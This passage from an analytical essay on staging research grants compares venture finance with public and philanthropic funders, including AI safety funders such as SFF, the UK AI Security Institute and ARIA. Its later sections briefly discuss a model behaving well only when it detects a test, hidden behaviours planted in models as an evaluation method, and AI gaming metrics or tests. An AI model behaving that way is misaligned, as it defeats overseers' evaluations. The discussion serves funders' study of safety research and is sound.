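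| Profit from success | An estimate of the social benefit of all the funder's grants together | It comes years later, often from people close to the funder |
| The founders' shares | Ownership of the invention, or the prospect of a larger grant | Ownership is worth little if the results are free for anyone to use |
| Rival investors | Other funders that accept the same evidence | There are few of them, and they may have no money to spare |
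| Board seats | Reports and site visits | The funder usually can't replace the people in charge |
| A sale or stock market listing | Adoption by a government or a larger donor | Few of them are looking for new projects |
| The fund's fixed life | A final date for the grant | The funder can extend it |

A funder with no profit at stake finds it easier to keep paying for a failing project. A venture fund's managers and investors lose money when it pays for a hopeless second round, but a grant officer who does the same loses nothing personally and avoids ending the work of people she may know well. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a planner who counted the founder's private benefit continued a project that a profit-seeking bank would have stopped. A charitable funder that cares about its grantees is in a similar position to the planner's.

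But a funder that doesn't need its money back can also avoid stopping too early. In the earlier example of a search with falling odds, the investor stopped after two of the seven periods worth funding because it needed part of each period's payoff to recover its money. A grant-maker can let the founder keep the whole payoff, which is enough to make her search in all seven periods instead of diverting the money. A founder who looks ahead to later payments would need more, so the grant-maker might still have to stop early. The advantage disappears if success wouldn't pay the founder anything, as when a team plans to make its findings free to use.

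### The proposal that foundations copy venture capitalists

In *Virtuous Capital*, Letts, Ryan and Grossman (1997) urged foundations to learn from venture investors. Foundations had put more than $10 billion into social programmes in 1995 alone, yet many people in the field complained that the programmes were not achieving their goals. Letts, Ryan and Grossman attributed part of the problem to foundations paying for programmes and neglecting the organisations that ran them. This neglect reflects a common attitude in nonprofits, described in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The New Economy and Venture Philanthropy*, that money spent on the organisation is lost to direct service.

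Letts and her colleagues drew six lessons from how venture capital investors manage risk, measure performance, work closely with a company, decide how much to give it, decide how long to stay, and plan their exit. Under most of these lessons, a foundation would give more money for longer and get more involved. It could follow them and still never stop a grant early, so the proposal borrowed more from the help venture investors give than from their readiness to withhold money.

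Critics replied quickly. *Venture Capital and Philanthropy* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 1999), by a writer who had worked in both fields, called the comparison seriously misleading and predicted that venture investors' tools would not work in organisations with such different goals. Sievers replied directly to the original article in *If Pigs Had Wings*, and said it started from the claim that foundation grants are failing. That claim needs more support than the frustration of people in the field. If a programme against poverty fails because nobody knows how to reduce poverty in that city, a more attentive funder may not help much.

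Another objection is that a funder's close involvement becomes interference. The Grantsmanship Center's *Enlightened Investment or Excessive Intrusion*, an early assessment that calls the 1997 article the movement's manifesto, raises this objection in its title. A startup founder can sometimes choose her investors, and she shares in any gain their advice produces, but a charity director with one large funder may have to follow its advice even if it is bad.

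These arguments were made largely without data. *The Construction and Evolution of Venture Philanthropy* found very little scholarly research on the subject, and most of the detailed writing came from people defending the approach, debating it or explaining how to do it. Public programmes provide better evidence on staged grants because some of them kept records of rejected applicants.

### A small first grant and a large second one

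The United States has funded research at small companies in two stages since the 1980s through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Eleven federal agencies must spend a share of their outside research budgets on it, and it paid out about $2.5 billion in 2017. In a presentation to the National Academies, the economist Sabrina Howell likened the two stages to a startup's seed money and first venture round. But the government takes no shares, doesn't ask the company to pay part of the cost and doesn't monitor the work.

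In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell studied the version run by the Department of Energy. She extended the work with census data in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), a report for the department covering more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

Howell compared firms that had only just won a grant with firms that had only just lost. Winners as a group were probably better companies to begin with, so comparing all of them with all the losers would overstate what the grants did. Each year the department's officials run competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination, and about eleven firms enter each one. The officials rank the firms with the help of outside experts, without knowing how many will win. A separate office decides the number of awards, based mainly on the budget.

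Suppose a competition has two awards. The firms ranked second and third are probably about equally good, but only the second gets the money. If the second-ranked firm later does better, that could be luck, but if firms just above the cutoff do better than firms just below it across 428 competitions, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison regression discontinuity.

With only eleven firms in a competition, neighbours in the ranking could still differ meaningfully in quality. Howell checked for this and found that, apart from deciding who got the money, a firm's rank did not predict how it did later. That supports her method, but it also suggests that the experts could not tell which of the firms they considered fundable would succeed, just as the venture partners' first scores barely predicted their companies' results.

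| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Largest award in 2013 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Intended length | 9 months | 2 years |
| What it pays for | Proof of concept | A larger or later demonstration |
| Firms compared | Those near the cut-off | All winners and all losers |
| Citations to the firm's patents | +250% | +100% |
| Employees | +19% | No significant effect |
| Payroll | +29% | No significant effect |
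| Revenue | +15% | No significant effect |

The first grant also raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, according to *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study. The effects were larger for firms that had more trouble raising money elsewhere. Howell concluded that this probably wasn't because investors took the award as a sign that a firm was good. The work the grant paid for seems a likelier reason, since a firm that has tested its idea can show investors the results.

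The second grant produced far fewer patent citations per dollar. Firms in the comparison for the first grant averaged 12 citations, so a 250 percent increase adds about 30, or 20 per $100,000. Firms in the comparison for the second grant averaged 20, so doubling that adds 20, or 2 per $100,000.

Howell could not use the cut-off to study the second grant because too few firms competed for each one. She instead compared all winners with all losers, which should, if anything, overstate the grant's benefit, and still found no significant effect on growth. But the sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect. Also, the firms that gained most from the first grant may have raised private money and never applied for the second.

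If that is what happened, the programme differs from a venture fund because the agency pays for the early test and private investors use the result to decide whether to pay for the next stage. This is close to what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf recommended for fields where early tests cost too much for profit-seeking investors. The programme may also have benefits that no investor could collect. Cohen et al. (2026) report evidence that the department's awards stimulate complementary work at other firms.

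Howell's results measure the effect of the grant money. They are only indirect evidence about staging, because they don't show whether the firms would have done better or worse with a single grant of $1.15 million.

Her data also show that reviewers somewhat favoured the firms that benefited least from another grant, a problem that a share price would help to prevent. Most firms applied once, but seven companies each sent in more than 50 applications. The effect of a first-stage grant on patent citations shrank by 20 percent with each award a firm had already won. Yet past awards from other agencies were the strongest predictor of a high rank. The advantage was modest, with 38 more of these awards moving a firm up by nearly one place.

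Open competition is also expensive for applicants. Investors and founders told Howell that an application could take one or two employees two months of full-time work. With eleven applicants for an average of 1.7 awards, that would be 13 to 26 months of work per award. At the average wage in her census data, about $64,000 a year, this work would cost $70,000 to $140,000, for an award of at most $150,000. The time estimate comes from only a few interviews, so the usual cost may be lower. But if a grant-maker adds more stages, each with its own competition, application costs could use up much of the benefit.

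Agencies still use the two stages. NASA now pays up to $225,000 for the first and up to $1.3 million for the second.

### Awards that grow with the evidence

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) was a fund inside USAID, the American government's foreign aid agency, from 2010 until 2025. It paid for ways to reduce poverty. Companies, university researchers and others could apply at any time of year, with an idea for any sector or country where USAID worked (Gallant, 2022, *In the Spotlight*).

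Devex's *New fund revives USAID's 'discovery engine' outside of government* describes a fund that gave small grants for pilots, then money for rigorous tests, then larger investments in projects with stronger evidence that they worked. The fund also looked at cost-effectiveness and at how a project might reach many more people.

By 2022 it had made 252 awards worth $172 million, an average of about $680,000 (USAID, 2022). About 2 percent of the 11,762 applications it had received led to an award, so most of the selection took place before the first payment. The 252 awards include both pilots and later stages, so the total doesn't show how many pilots received second-stage funding.

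USAID put the social return at $17 for each dollar spent, citing Michael Kremer, Sasha Gallant, Olga Rostapshova and Milan Thomas's study of the fund's early awards. Kremer, who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics, co-founded the fund. In *Which Development Innovations Scale?*, Kremer and Thomas write that the returns on such portfolios seem to be large and to come from a handful of projects that reached very many people.

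A hypothetical fund gives 40 projects $250,000 each. One produces $170 million of benefits and the others produce nothing. The fund's return is 17 to 1 on the full $10 million, including the money spent on the 39 failures. The Center for Global Development reports that Kremer and his co-authors defend innovation funds by the results of the whole portfolio.

But the estimate now depends entirely on one project. If other donors paid for half of the project's growth and deserve half the credit, the return falls to 8.5 to 1. If the project would have spread just as far without the fund, the return is zero. A venture fund can calculate its own return from the cash it gets from a sale, without settling such questions.

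The 17 to 1 estimate also came from people close to the fund. In slides published by the International Economic Association (2022), Kremer disclosed that he was the fund's scientific director and had helped to develop some of the projects. Gallant worked for USAID. USAID's older *DIV 10 Year Look Back Report* had credited the same four researchers with an estimate of 5 to 1. An early estimate can rise for good reasons, such as when successful projects go on reaching people, but a threefold change suggests how uncertain these figures are. A funder that relied on them to decide between two portfolios could easily choose the wrong one.

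### What happened when the funder closed

In 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and shut down USAID, and DIV closed with it. DIV's grantees lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their results. This is an extreme case of financing risk, because many of the grantees had no similar funder to turn to.

Some organisations had already done work that the government had not paid for. ImpactAlpha's *Open Road raises $14 million to bridge funding gaps* describes loans to organisations in this position, starting with DIV's grantees, whose projects made up a $65 million portfolio. The organisations repay the loans if the government pays what it owes. Otherwise the loans become grants, which Open Road expected to happen with most of them. A venture fund that rescues a company in a slump can demand cheap shares to compensate for the risk, but a lender to charities can't, so it needs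 donors who are willing to lose the money.

The fund's former leaders raised $20 million for projects that had lost their funding, and in February 2026 they reopened the fund as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund. By then donors had promised another $28 million for the next four years, according to DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions*. Fortune (2026) reports that the whole $48 million came from two private donors. The $28 million is $7 million a year, about half of the original fund's average annual spending up to 2022. Relying on two donors also leaves the new fund vulnerable to losing its funding again.

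The French Development Agency modelled a similar fund on DIV. The two funds had supported some projects jointly and used the same definitions of evidence, so a grantee could take its results from one to the other without starting again. This is probably the closest that grant-making comes to a rival investor. But Devex's *The DIV Fund* reports that applications to the French fund rose by 80 percent in 2025. Without a larger budget, it could not have taken on everyone the American fund had left behind.

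Even a project that passes every test needs someone to pay for it afterwards, so a $200,000 pilot is a poor use of money if nobody will fund the programme it was meant to test. CSIS's *Donor Funding Models for Innovation*, a review of donors' innovation funds, finds that too little money is available to expand projects that work and that donors remain too cautious.

### A charity incubator that reports its closures

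Few grant-makers say how many of their projects end, but Charity Entrepreneurship publishes an estimate. The programme recruits founders and helps them start charities based on ideas it has already researched. It gives each new charity between $50,000 and $200,000, and other donors mostly decide what happens next.

In early 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* divided its charities into three groups. About 40 percent did at least as much good per dollar as the strongest charities in their fields. Another 40 percent were having some effect, but it was smaller or less clear. The remaining 20 percent had closed or might close. The incubator made these estimates itself, though it used the standards of outside charity evaluators such as GiveWell. An evaluator that had no part in starting a charity can provide some of the independent judgment that a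 new investor's price provides in venture financing.

By comparison, Ewens and colleagues counted 51 percent of the startups in their cloud computing study as failures. The incubator's charities may fail less often because it researches the ideas before anyone starts work, or because donors keep mediocre charities going when investors would have closed mediocre companies. The published shares are consistent with both explanations.

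Projects that neither fail nor excel are the hardest to judge. A venture fund has to sell or close a company that survives without growing, because the fund must end. A charity in the same state can continue as long as donors support it. Suppose it spends $500,000 a year and does 60 percent as much good per dollar as the strongest charities. If those charities can use more money equally well, moving its budget to them would do as much extra good as giving them another $200,000 a year. A grant-maker that stops funding only projects that do no good would keep funding the weaker charity.

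The incubator Charity Entrepreneurship doesn't aim for a low closure rate. It told a reader that the average effect of its charities could improve even if more of them closed, as long as more also had large successes. It expected about one in five to shut down.

### Paying a research organisation by milestones

These programmes all pay a company, a project or a small charity in stages. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is now trying the same with whole research organisations. It proposed the scheme in December 2025 as Tech Labs, later renamed it X-Labs, and in May 2026 announced $1.5 billion for it over the next decade. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had already used the name X-Labs in an August 2025 proposal for 25 independent, federally funded research organisations, AIP reports.

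A team first gets up to $1.5 million for a preparation phase of about nine months. NSF then decides which teams advance to the next phase, which pays between $10 million and $50 million a year for two to three years, according to NSF (2026). NSF makes a similar decision before a further phase. Teams have to work independently of any parent institution and control their own hiring, spending and inventions.

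The first decision can release up to a hundred times what the preparation phase cost. By then, the NSF solicitation mostly requires plans from each team, covering governance, data, security, inventions and future milestones, and technical results are optional. The preparation phase can therefore show whether a team can set up an organisation, but it may reveal little about whether the technology will work, which is still the larger uncertainty when the annual payments begin.

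Each team must also submit small, medium and large budgets for the next phase, so that NSF can see what it would lose by spending less. NSF can then choose a smaller budget instead of having to pay in full or stop the project.

Once the main phase begins, NSF pays for two kinds of milestone. Reporting Milestones are quarterly reports and meetings, which provide steady but limited income. Progress Milestones are measurable results, mostly technical, and should account for substantially more of the money. NSF pays only after it accepts the documented result.

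Pipewright's tranche paid for the next stage of work once the utility signed, whereas an X-Lab has to do the work before it is paid. Suppose a lab spends $5 million a quarter, and NSF pays it $1.5 million a quarter for reports and $7 million every six months for a technical result. Just before the first $7 million arrives, the lab has spent $10 million and received $1.5 million. A new organisation is unlikely to have the other $8.5 million, so it would have to start smaller and grow as the payments come in, which NSF seems to expect. A lab that misses a result still gets paid for its reports, so it would probably shrink before it closed.

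The teams propose their own milestones, which gives them a reason to choose easy ones. A $7 million milestone is worth $6.3 million on average to a lab with a 90 percent chance of reaching it, but only $2.1 million if the chance is 30 percent. NSF would have to pay $21 million for the harder milestone to make it equally attractive.

NSF tries to counter this by tolerating some failure. It asks for ambitious goals, says it expects even good teams to miss some of them, and doesn't require a team to reach every milestone to qualify for the next phase. Teams can also ask to renegotiate milestones when the technology changes. These terms make it safer to attempt something difficult, but they also mean that NSF has to rely largely on its own judgment to decide which teams advance. A team that missed its goals can argue that it made significant progress, or that the goals should have been different,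 and Adner and Levinthal's objection to projects with movable goals would then apply.

NSF can limit this problem by making teams compete for the same money. Spread evenly over ten years, $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, enough for three laboratories at the highest rate or fifteen at the lowest. If NSF starts with more teams than it can afford to continue, it has to stop funding some, however good their explanations are. For the first topic, NSF plans to start teams in November 2026 and begin deciding whether to continue them in June 2027.

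## Staging a grant for AI safety research

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers didn't intend. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant for this work usually has no product to inspect or customers to ask. Several funders in the field pay for a fixed period, then expect the team to apply again, so their grants resemble venture rounds more than tranches.

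### Renewal by new application

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. For 2026, it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, some of it for other causes such as animal welfare. Past grantees have to submit a new application, and an earlier grant does not guarantee another. The panel of judges changes with every round.

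A new panel, like a new investor in a startup, has the advantage of having no earlier decision to defend. But it may know little about what the team did with its last grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) doesn't ask grantees for reports, though the body that pays out the money may, and the fund generally doesn't track their work after a grant. The panel probably has to rely heavily on what applicants write about themselves. A funder that doesn't follow its grantees will also find it hard to learn how often its judgments are right.

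The timing of the rounds limits what a team can show. Applications for the main 2026 round closed in April, and the fund expected to announce its choices in September and pay by the end of the year. If a team receives its money in November and the next deadline again falls in April, it has five months to produce an interim result, but the money has to last about a year.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads a fund called the Alignment Project. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and the recommended length is four to six months, though the fund considers longer projects case by case. The fund started with £15 million and has grown to more than £27 million, and its backers include several governments, OpenAI and Anthropic (UK AI Security Institute).

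Projects this short could serve as a first test, but only if someone pays for the next stage. The UK AI Security Institute expected to reopen applications in summer 2026 (*Our priority research areas*), but later wrote that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it planned other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). A team that had counted on the summer call would have faced the same financing risk as a startup. Unless the institute extended the team's grant, it would have had to look elsewhere for money, however good its results.

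The UK AI Security Institute has more frequent chances to stop funding a project under another of its schemes, the Challenge Fund. It pays these grants monthly, after the work is done and the team has reported on its milestones. A small new organisation, like an X-Lab, may struggle to cover its costs until it is paid, and the institute pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded some groups through a series of separate grants. One is ARENA, which trains people in the engineering skills needed for safety research. After a first grant in November 2023, ARENA received £245,895 in July 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which reproduces the funder's description. It received another £845,790 in January 2025 (Longterm Wiki). These three grants in fourteen months, the third more than three times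 the size of the second, closely resemble the financing of a growing startup. The descriptions give the purpose of the grants but not the results that led to the larger one.

Other funders also leave room for individual judgment. According to a reply in the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, each fund manager decided whether to estimate a grant's value in numbers. A manager who makes no estimate may still judge well, but will find it harder to say later which result should have changed the decision.

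Some renewals depend on more than the grantee's results. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports public-interest groups working on AI, describes its decisions in *What we learned from our renewals process*. Its criteria included whether the renewed groups would cover a range of expertise and countries, and whether its partner foundations were unlikely to fund a group directly. It also limited each increase to 30 percent of the current grant, which makes budgets predictable but stops the fund from moving much money to its best performers.

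More frequent funding decisions would also require more grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and check suitable projects. Recruiters have reason to emphasise a shortage, but if the claim is roughly right, an extra review of an existing grant could delay the first review of a new one.

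### Small early grants and the people who choose them

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes small, fast grants before its annual decision. About 40 people, whom the fund calls Speculators, can each approve these grants from a budget that is typically $400,000, according to the fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025). A decision can take as little as a week, while a full round takes six to eight months.

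The annual panel later judges the same application. If it recommends $300,000 for a team that has already received $50,000, the team gets another $250,000. If it recommends nothing, the team keeps the $50,000.

The panel's judgment also affects how much the Speculator can give away next time. In the fund's example, a Speculator starts with $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which leaves her $150,000. The panel considers the grant about two thirds as valuable as the best use of money in the round, so it counts as $33,000. Tallinn has decided to refill the budgets at three times this value, which adds $99,000 and brings her budget to $249,000. If the panel had considered the grant worthless, her budget would have stayed at $150,000.

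Unlike most grant officers, a Speculator loses influence if her grants turn out badly, though she never receives any of the money herself. But the panel may judge a grant within months, often before the research can have produced much. She therefore gains by predicting what the panel will think, which may differ from what will work.

The early grants are also a weak filter. Applicants need one to be sure the annual panel will consider them, and over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The early grants therefore seem to serve mainly to get applicants considered by the panel and to give them money quickly.

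The fund also uses outside donors' opinions. Under a matching pledge, it might promise $2 for every $1 that a team raises elsewhere, up to a limit. This resembles a venture fund's condition that it will invest only if a new investor does, but a matched donor applies a less demanding standard than the new investor. A donor who gives $1 brings the team $3, so she may give even if she thinks each dollar of the team's spending does only 40 cents' worth of good.

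### How ARIA stopped an £18 million award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government's funder of ambitious research, has published an unusually candid account of stopping a planned stage of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. The original plan was to keep a powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, such as one that runs part of an electricity grid. Some teams would build software for writing the safety proofs, one organisation would do the machine learning, and other teams would apply the results in industry.

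ARIA divided the machine learning work into two phases. It first paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It then planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for about two years. In the call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for technical milestones, quarterly reports and promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. The call did not specify any milestone that would end the award if missed.

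Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Shortly before the deadline, David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, as he recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would soon exist anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could, but he and the chief executive both agreed.

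ARIA stopped because of news from outside the programme, although no team had missed a target. Milestones are a poor way to track such news. A team could have met every milestone and still produced something that a commercial model could match a few months later.

Stopping was also easier than it would have been a year later. ARIA had not yet chosen a team, so Dalrymple had no relationship to protect and nobody would lose a job created by the award. Applicants did lose the time they had spent on proposals of 30 to 50 pages. The suggestion also came from someone who did not run the programme, which fits the earlier evidence that people find it hard to apply a stopping rule to their own projects.

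ARIA was gentler with teams it had already funded. It let their projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress, but it cancelled the next call for industrial applications (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). Like most venture investors, it stopped projects by not paying for another stage.

ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme and moved it to the proof-writing software, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan Ammann wrote after succeeding Dalrymple as director. She adds that governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematical safeguards. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

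Adner and Levinthal warned that a team can always find a new goal when the old one fails. This change partly fits their description, because the new director had helped to run the programme from the start. However, the news about AI progress was real, and the new plan may well be better. A stricter policy would return the £18 million to ARIA's general budget and make the new plan compete for it.

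Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, funds research on whether AI agents can deal with one another safely, and it includes an explicit decision about whether to continue. One partner will build a testing ground under a 12-month contract, which ARIA can extend to three years if the partner performs well (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*). Research teams can get 3 to 18 months of funding, which may be renewed (ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026)).

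| Funding | Length | Next decision or review |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One grant, with no set length | New application, judged by a new panel |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Usually 4 to 6 months | Similar call unlikely in 2026 |
| ARIA, cancelled machine learning award | About 2 years | Quarterly reports against milestones |
| ARIA's testing ground | 12 months, up to 3 years | Extension based on performance |
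| ARIA's Scaling Trust research | 3 to 18 months | Possible renewal |

### What a test of a $4 million agenda is worth

An invented example shows when a safety funder gains from a review that might end a grant. A research agenda costs $4 million and has a 6 percent chance of producing a result the funder values at $50 million. Its expected value is $3 million, so a funder that pays for all of it at once loses $1 million on average.

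Suppose the first $0.4 million pays for work that also serves as a test, and the funder pays the other $3.6 million only if the agenda passes. Of the agendas that would succeed with full funding, 80 percent pass the test, and of those that would fail, 20 percent pass. Out of 1,000 such agendas, 60 would succeed, and 48 of these pass. Of the 940 that would fail, 188 pass. The funder spends $400 million on tests and about $850 million on finishing the 236 agendas that passed, and gets $2.4 billion of value from the 48 successes. The net gain averages about $1.15 million for each of the 1,000 agendas.

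In general, let p be the chance of success, s the pass rate of agendas that would succeed, and f the pass rate of those that would not. With V as the value of success, X the cost of the test and Y the cost of the rest, the average gain is

p × s × V − (p × s + (1 − p) × f) × Y − X

The table changes one thing at a time.

| Plan | Share of agendas that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Average gain per agenda |
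|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $4 million at once | No test | 6% overall | −$1.00 million |
| Test with pass rates of 80% and 20% | 24% | 20% | $1.15 million |
| Less informative test, with pass rates of 60% and 40% | 41% | 9% | −$0.08 million |
| Gaming lifts the false pass rate to 60% | 61% | 8% | −$0.20 million |
| Funder renews half of the failed agendas anyway | 24% | 20% | $0.08 million |
| 30% of agendas that pass find no further money | 24% | 20% | $0.69 million |

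Even with the less informative test, the funder should continue after a pass, because the agenda is then worth about $4.4 million and costs $3.6 million to finish. But the gain from continuing averages only $0.32 million per agenda tested, less than the $0.4 million the test costs, so the funder would do better not to start. The same is true if gaming lets more than about 54 percent of the bad agendas pass.

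Renewing failed agendas does more damage than running short of money for good ones. A funder that renews more than about 53 percent of failures loses money overall, while one that can't pay for 70 percent of passes still comes out slightly ahead. This is because a funder that can't renew a pass loses a valuable project but keeps its $3.6 million, while one that renews a failure spends that amount and usually gets nothing back.

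The test also rejects 12 of the 60 agendas that would have succeeded. To save those 12, the funder would have to finish all 764 agendas that failed the test, at a cost of $2.75 billion. If the funder values each success at $50 million, the 12 are worth only $600 million, and it is right to stop all 764. But people who hope to prevent a catastrophe may value success much more highly. Above about $229 million per success, even an agenda that fails the test is worth finishing, so the test result no longer affects the decision.

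Such a funder may still need the test if its budget is limited. With $100 million, it could pay for 25 agendas in full and expect 1.5 successes. With the test, the same money covers 80 agendas and produces 3.8 successes on average. This advantage doesn't depend on the value of a success, but it requires 80 agendas of equal quality. If only 25 exist, testing them saves about $69 million but reduces the expected successes from 1.5 to 1.2. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggests that safety research may soon have more money than good projects. If so, funders who value success very highly have less reason to stop projects early.

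A review also lets the funder respond to outside news, as ARIA did. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that general progress in AI will make the agenda unnecessary. If the funder learns whether this has happened only at the end, the average gain with the original test falls from $1.15 million to $0.19 million. If it learns by the time of the review, and stops unnecessary agendas even if they passed the test, the average gain is $0.53 million.

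Failed safety research can also do harm. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, which describes how the fund chooses grants to reduce AI risk, points out that a failed startup usually costs an investor only the money invested, while a bad grant can, for instance, speed up AI development or make dangerous AI look safe. Suppose one in ten unsuccessful agendas does $50 million of harm if it receives the second payment. The staged plan's gain then falls to $0.21 million, but a funder that paid for everything at once would lose $5.7 million on average.

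Slow decisions can also use up much of the gain. If keeping a team together while it waits for an answer costs $0.5 million, and the funder pays this whatever the result, the gain falls from $1.15 million to $0.65 million. A full Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, and keeping several researchers together for that long could easily cost $0.5 million.

### Results that could change a funder's mind

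A useful interim result is one that sound research agendas produce much more often than unsound ones. Many signs of progress don't meet this standard, because a team can hire good people, build software and finish reports on time whether or not its central idea works.

One team in the Safeguarded AI programme, led by the startup HASH, studied how AI could make supplies of medicines more reliable. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. This is real progress, and it helps show that someone would want the product and that the problem can be modelled. It probably shows less about whether anyone can prove that an AI system managing the supplies would be safe.

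ARIA's new cybersecurity projects include a more demanding test. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important software and prove mathematically that it has certain security properties. In each eight-week cycle, the teams spend six weeks building and proving, an independent team spends a week trying to break the result, and the last week goes to reviewing the attack and choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, which makes it harder to hide a weakness from them.

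A team that starts in September 2026 can complete about eight cycles by the end of November 2027. If it has £3 million, each cycle costs about £375,000, so ARIA gets its first independent result after spending an eighth of the money.

A successful attack is clear evidence of a flaw, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose half of the systems have a serious flaw, and the attackers find it 60 percent of the time. A system that survives would still have a 29 percent chance of being flawed. ARIA could reduce that chance by giving the attackers more time, though that would leave less time for building.

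ARIA also pays for attacks because a proof shows only that software meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do, and the specification may leave out a way of breaking in. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, also combined proofs with attacks. Its researchers used proofs to harden the software of real vehicles, including a piloted helicopter, and the vehicles then withstood determined attacks.

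The cycles aren't a stopping rule, since ARIA describes them as a way to learn quickly and choose more ambitious targets. A team whose system fails could propose an easier target for the next cycle, although ARIA would have to approve it. ARIA could limit this by deciding in advance how many broken systems would end an award.

For the machine learning award it later cancelled, ARIA asked applicants to measure how well existing tools performed and to predict how much those tools would improve without the award. Suppose existing tools can complete 30 percent of a set of proofs at the start, and the team's system completes 70 percent a year later. If the best commercial model can complete 65 percent by then, the award has added only 5 percentage points, but the team would still meet a milestone of 70 percent. ARIA cancelled the award without having a team run this comparison, because of expected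 progress in existing models.

The same call invited applicants to list many research ideas and expect to drop most of them. This lets the researchers, who know the most about their own results, make much of the decision about what to stop. They have less reason to hide a failed idea if they keep their salaries after dropping it. ARIA likewise encourages teams to discuss delays and changes of direction early, and treats failure as something to learn from. But researchers who can safely drop an idea still have a reason to defend the whole agenda.

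Some safety questions are much harder to test than others. The UK AI Security Institute's research priorities include how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Researchers can test an answer to the first question today by instructing a model to misbehave and seeing whether the safeguards hold. They can't test an answer to the second just by training a model and observing that it behaves well, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce the same result.

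Such a test might pass 95 percent of sound methods and 80 percent of unsound ones. In the $4 million example, a pass would raise the chance of success only from 6 to 7 percent. Even then, the agenda would be worth $3.5 million and cost $3.6 million to finish. The test would be worthless because the funder should stop whatever the result.

A funder could get more information by having one group secretly train a bad behaviour into a model and asking another group to find it. Unsound methods should then fail more often. But a method that finds planted behaviour might still not find behaviour that arose by itself, perhaps in a more capable model that doesn't exist yet.

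### Whether automated research makes tests cheaper

AI systems can now do some of the research that a first grant pays for. Mathematical proofs about software are a good example, because they are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Before AI could help, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA. ARIA also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which general-purpose AI models had to write software and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third.

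A small, trusted program can check these proofs no matter how an AI found them. Dalrymple argues in ARIA's interview that this makes cheating much harder. An AI that has to pass a list of tests may write software that handles only those cases, while a proof has to cover every case. For such problems, automation can lower the cost of a test without making its result less reliable.

People still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. Ammann expects this to become the main task for humans as AI systems produce more of the proofs. A safety question without an agreed specification, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, would need even more human judgment. AI could still write the code and run the experiments, which would make testing such a question somewhat cheaper. Automation therefore seems likely to save the most money on problems with checkable answers,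 and some on the others.

Suppose that $0.3 million of the $0.4 million test pays for doing the work and $0.1 million for judging it. If AI cuts the cost of the work by 90 percent, the test costs $0.13 million and the staged plan's gain rises from $1.15 million to $1.42 million. But this increase disappears if the false pass rate rises from 20 to 28 percent. That could happen if AI systems produce convincing results faster than people can examine them, or find ways to score well on a measure without solving the problem.

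Automation may also make the rest of the agenda cheaper, which reduces the value of stopping. In the example, an agenda that fails its test is still worth about $0.8 million on average. The funder should therefore stop it if the second stage costs $3.6 million, but should finish every agenda, including those that fail the test, if AI cuts that cost to $0.36 million.

Cheap tests are therefore most useful when the later work stays expensive, as it did for web companies once they could rent computers. Some safety research is probably like this, because automated work needs computing power as well as people. ARIA expects its cybersecurity teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. Over eight cycles, that could come to £1.6 million, more than half of a £3 million award.

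## How AI laboratories continue or end safety research

The companies that build advanced AI also employ many of the people who study its dangers, and their managers can end a project without laying anyone off. If Pipewright had been a project inside a large water-meter company, the company could have moved the two engineers to another product the week after the plastic-pipe result. The engineers would have lost much less than founders do, so they would have had less reason to hide the result or plead for another attempt.

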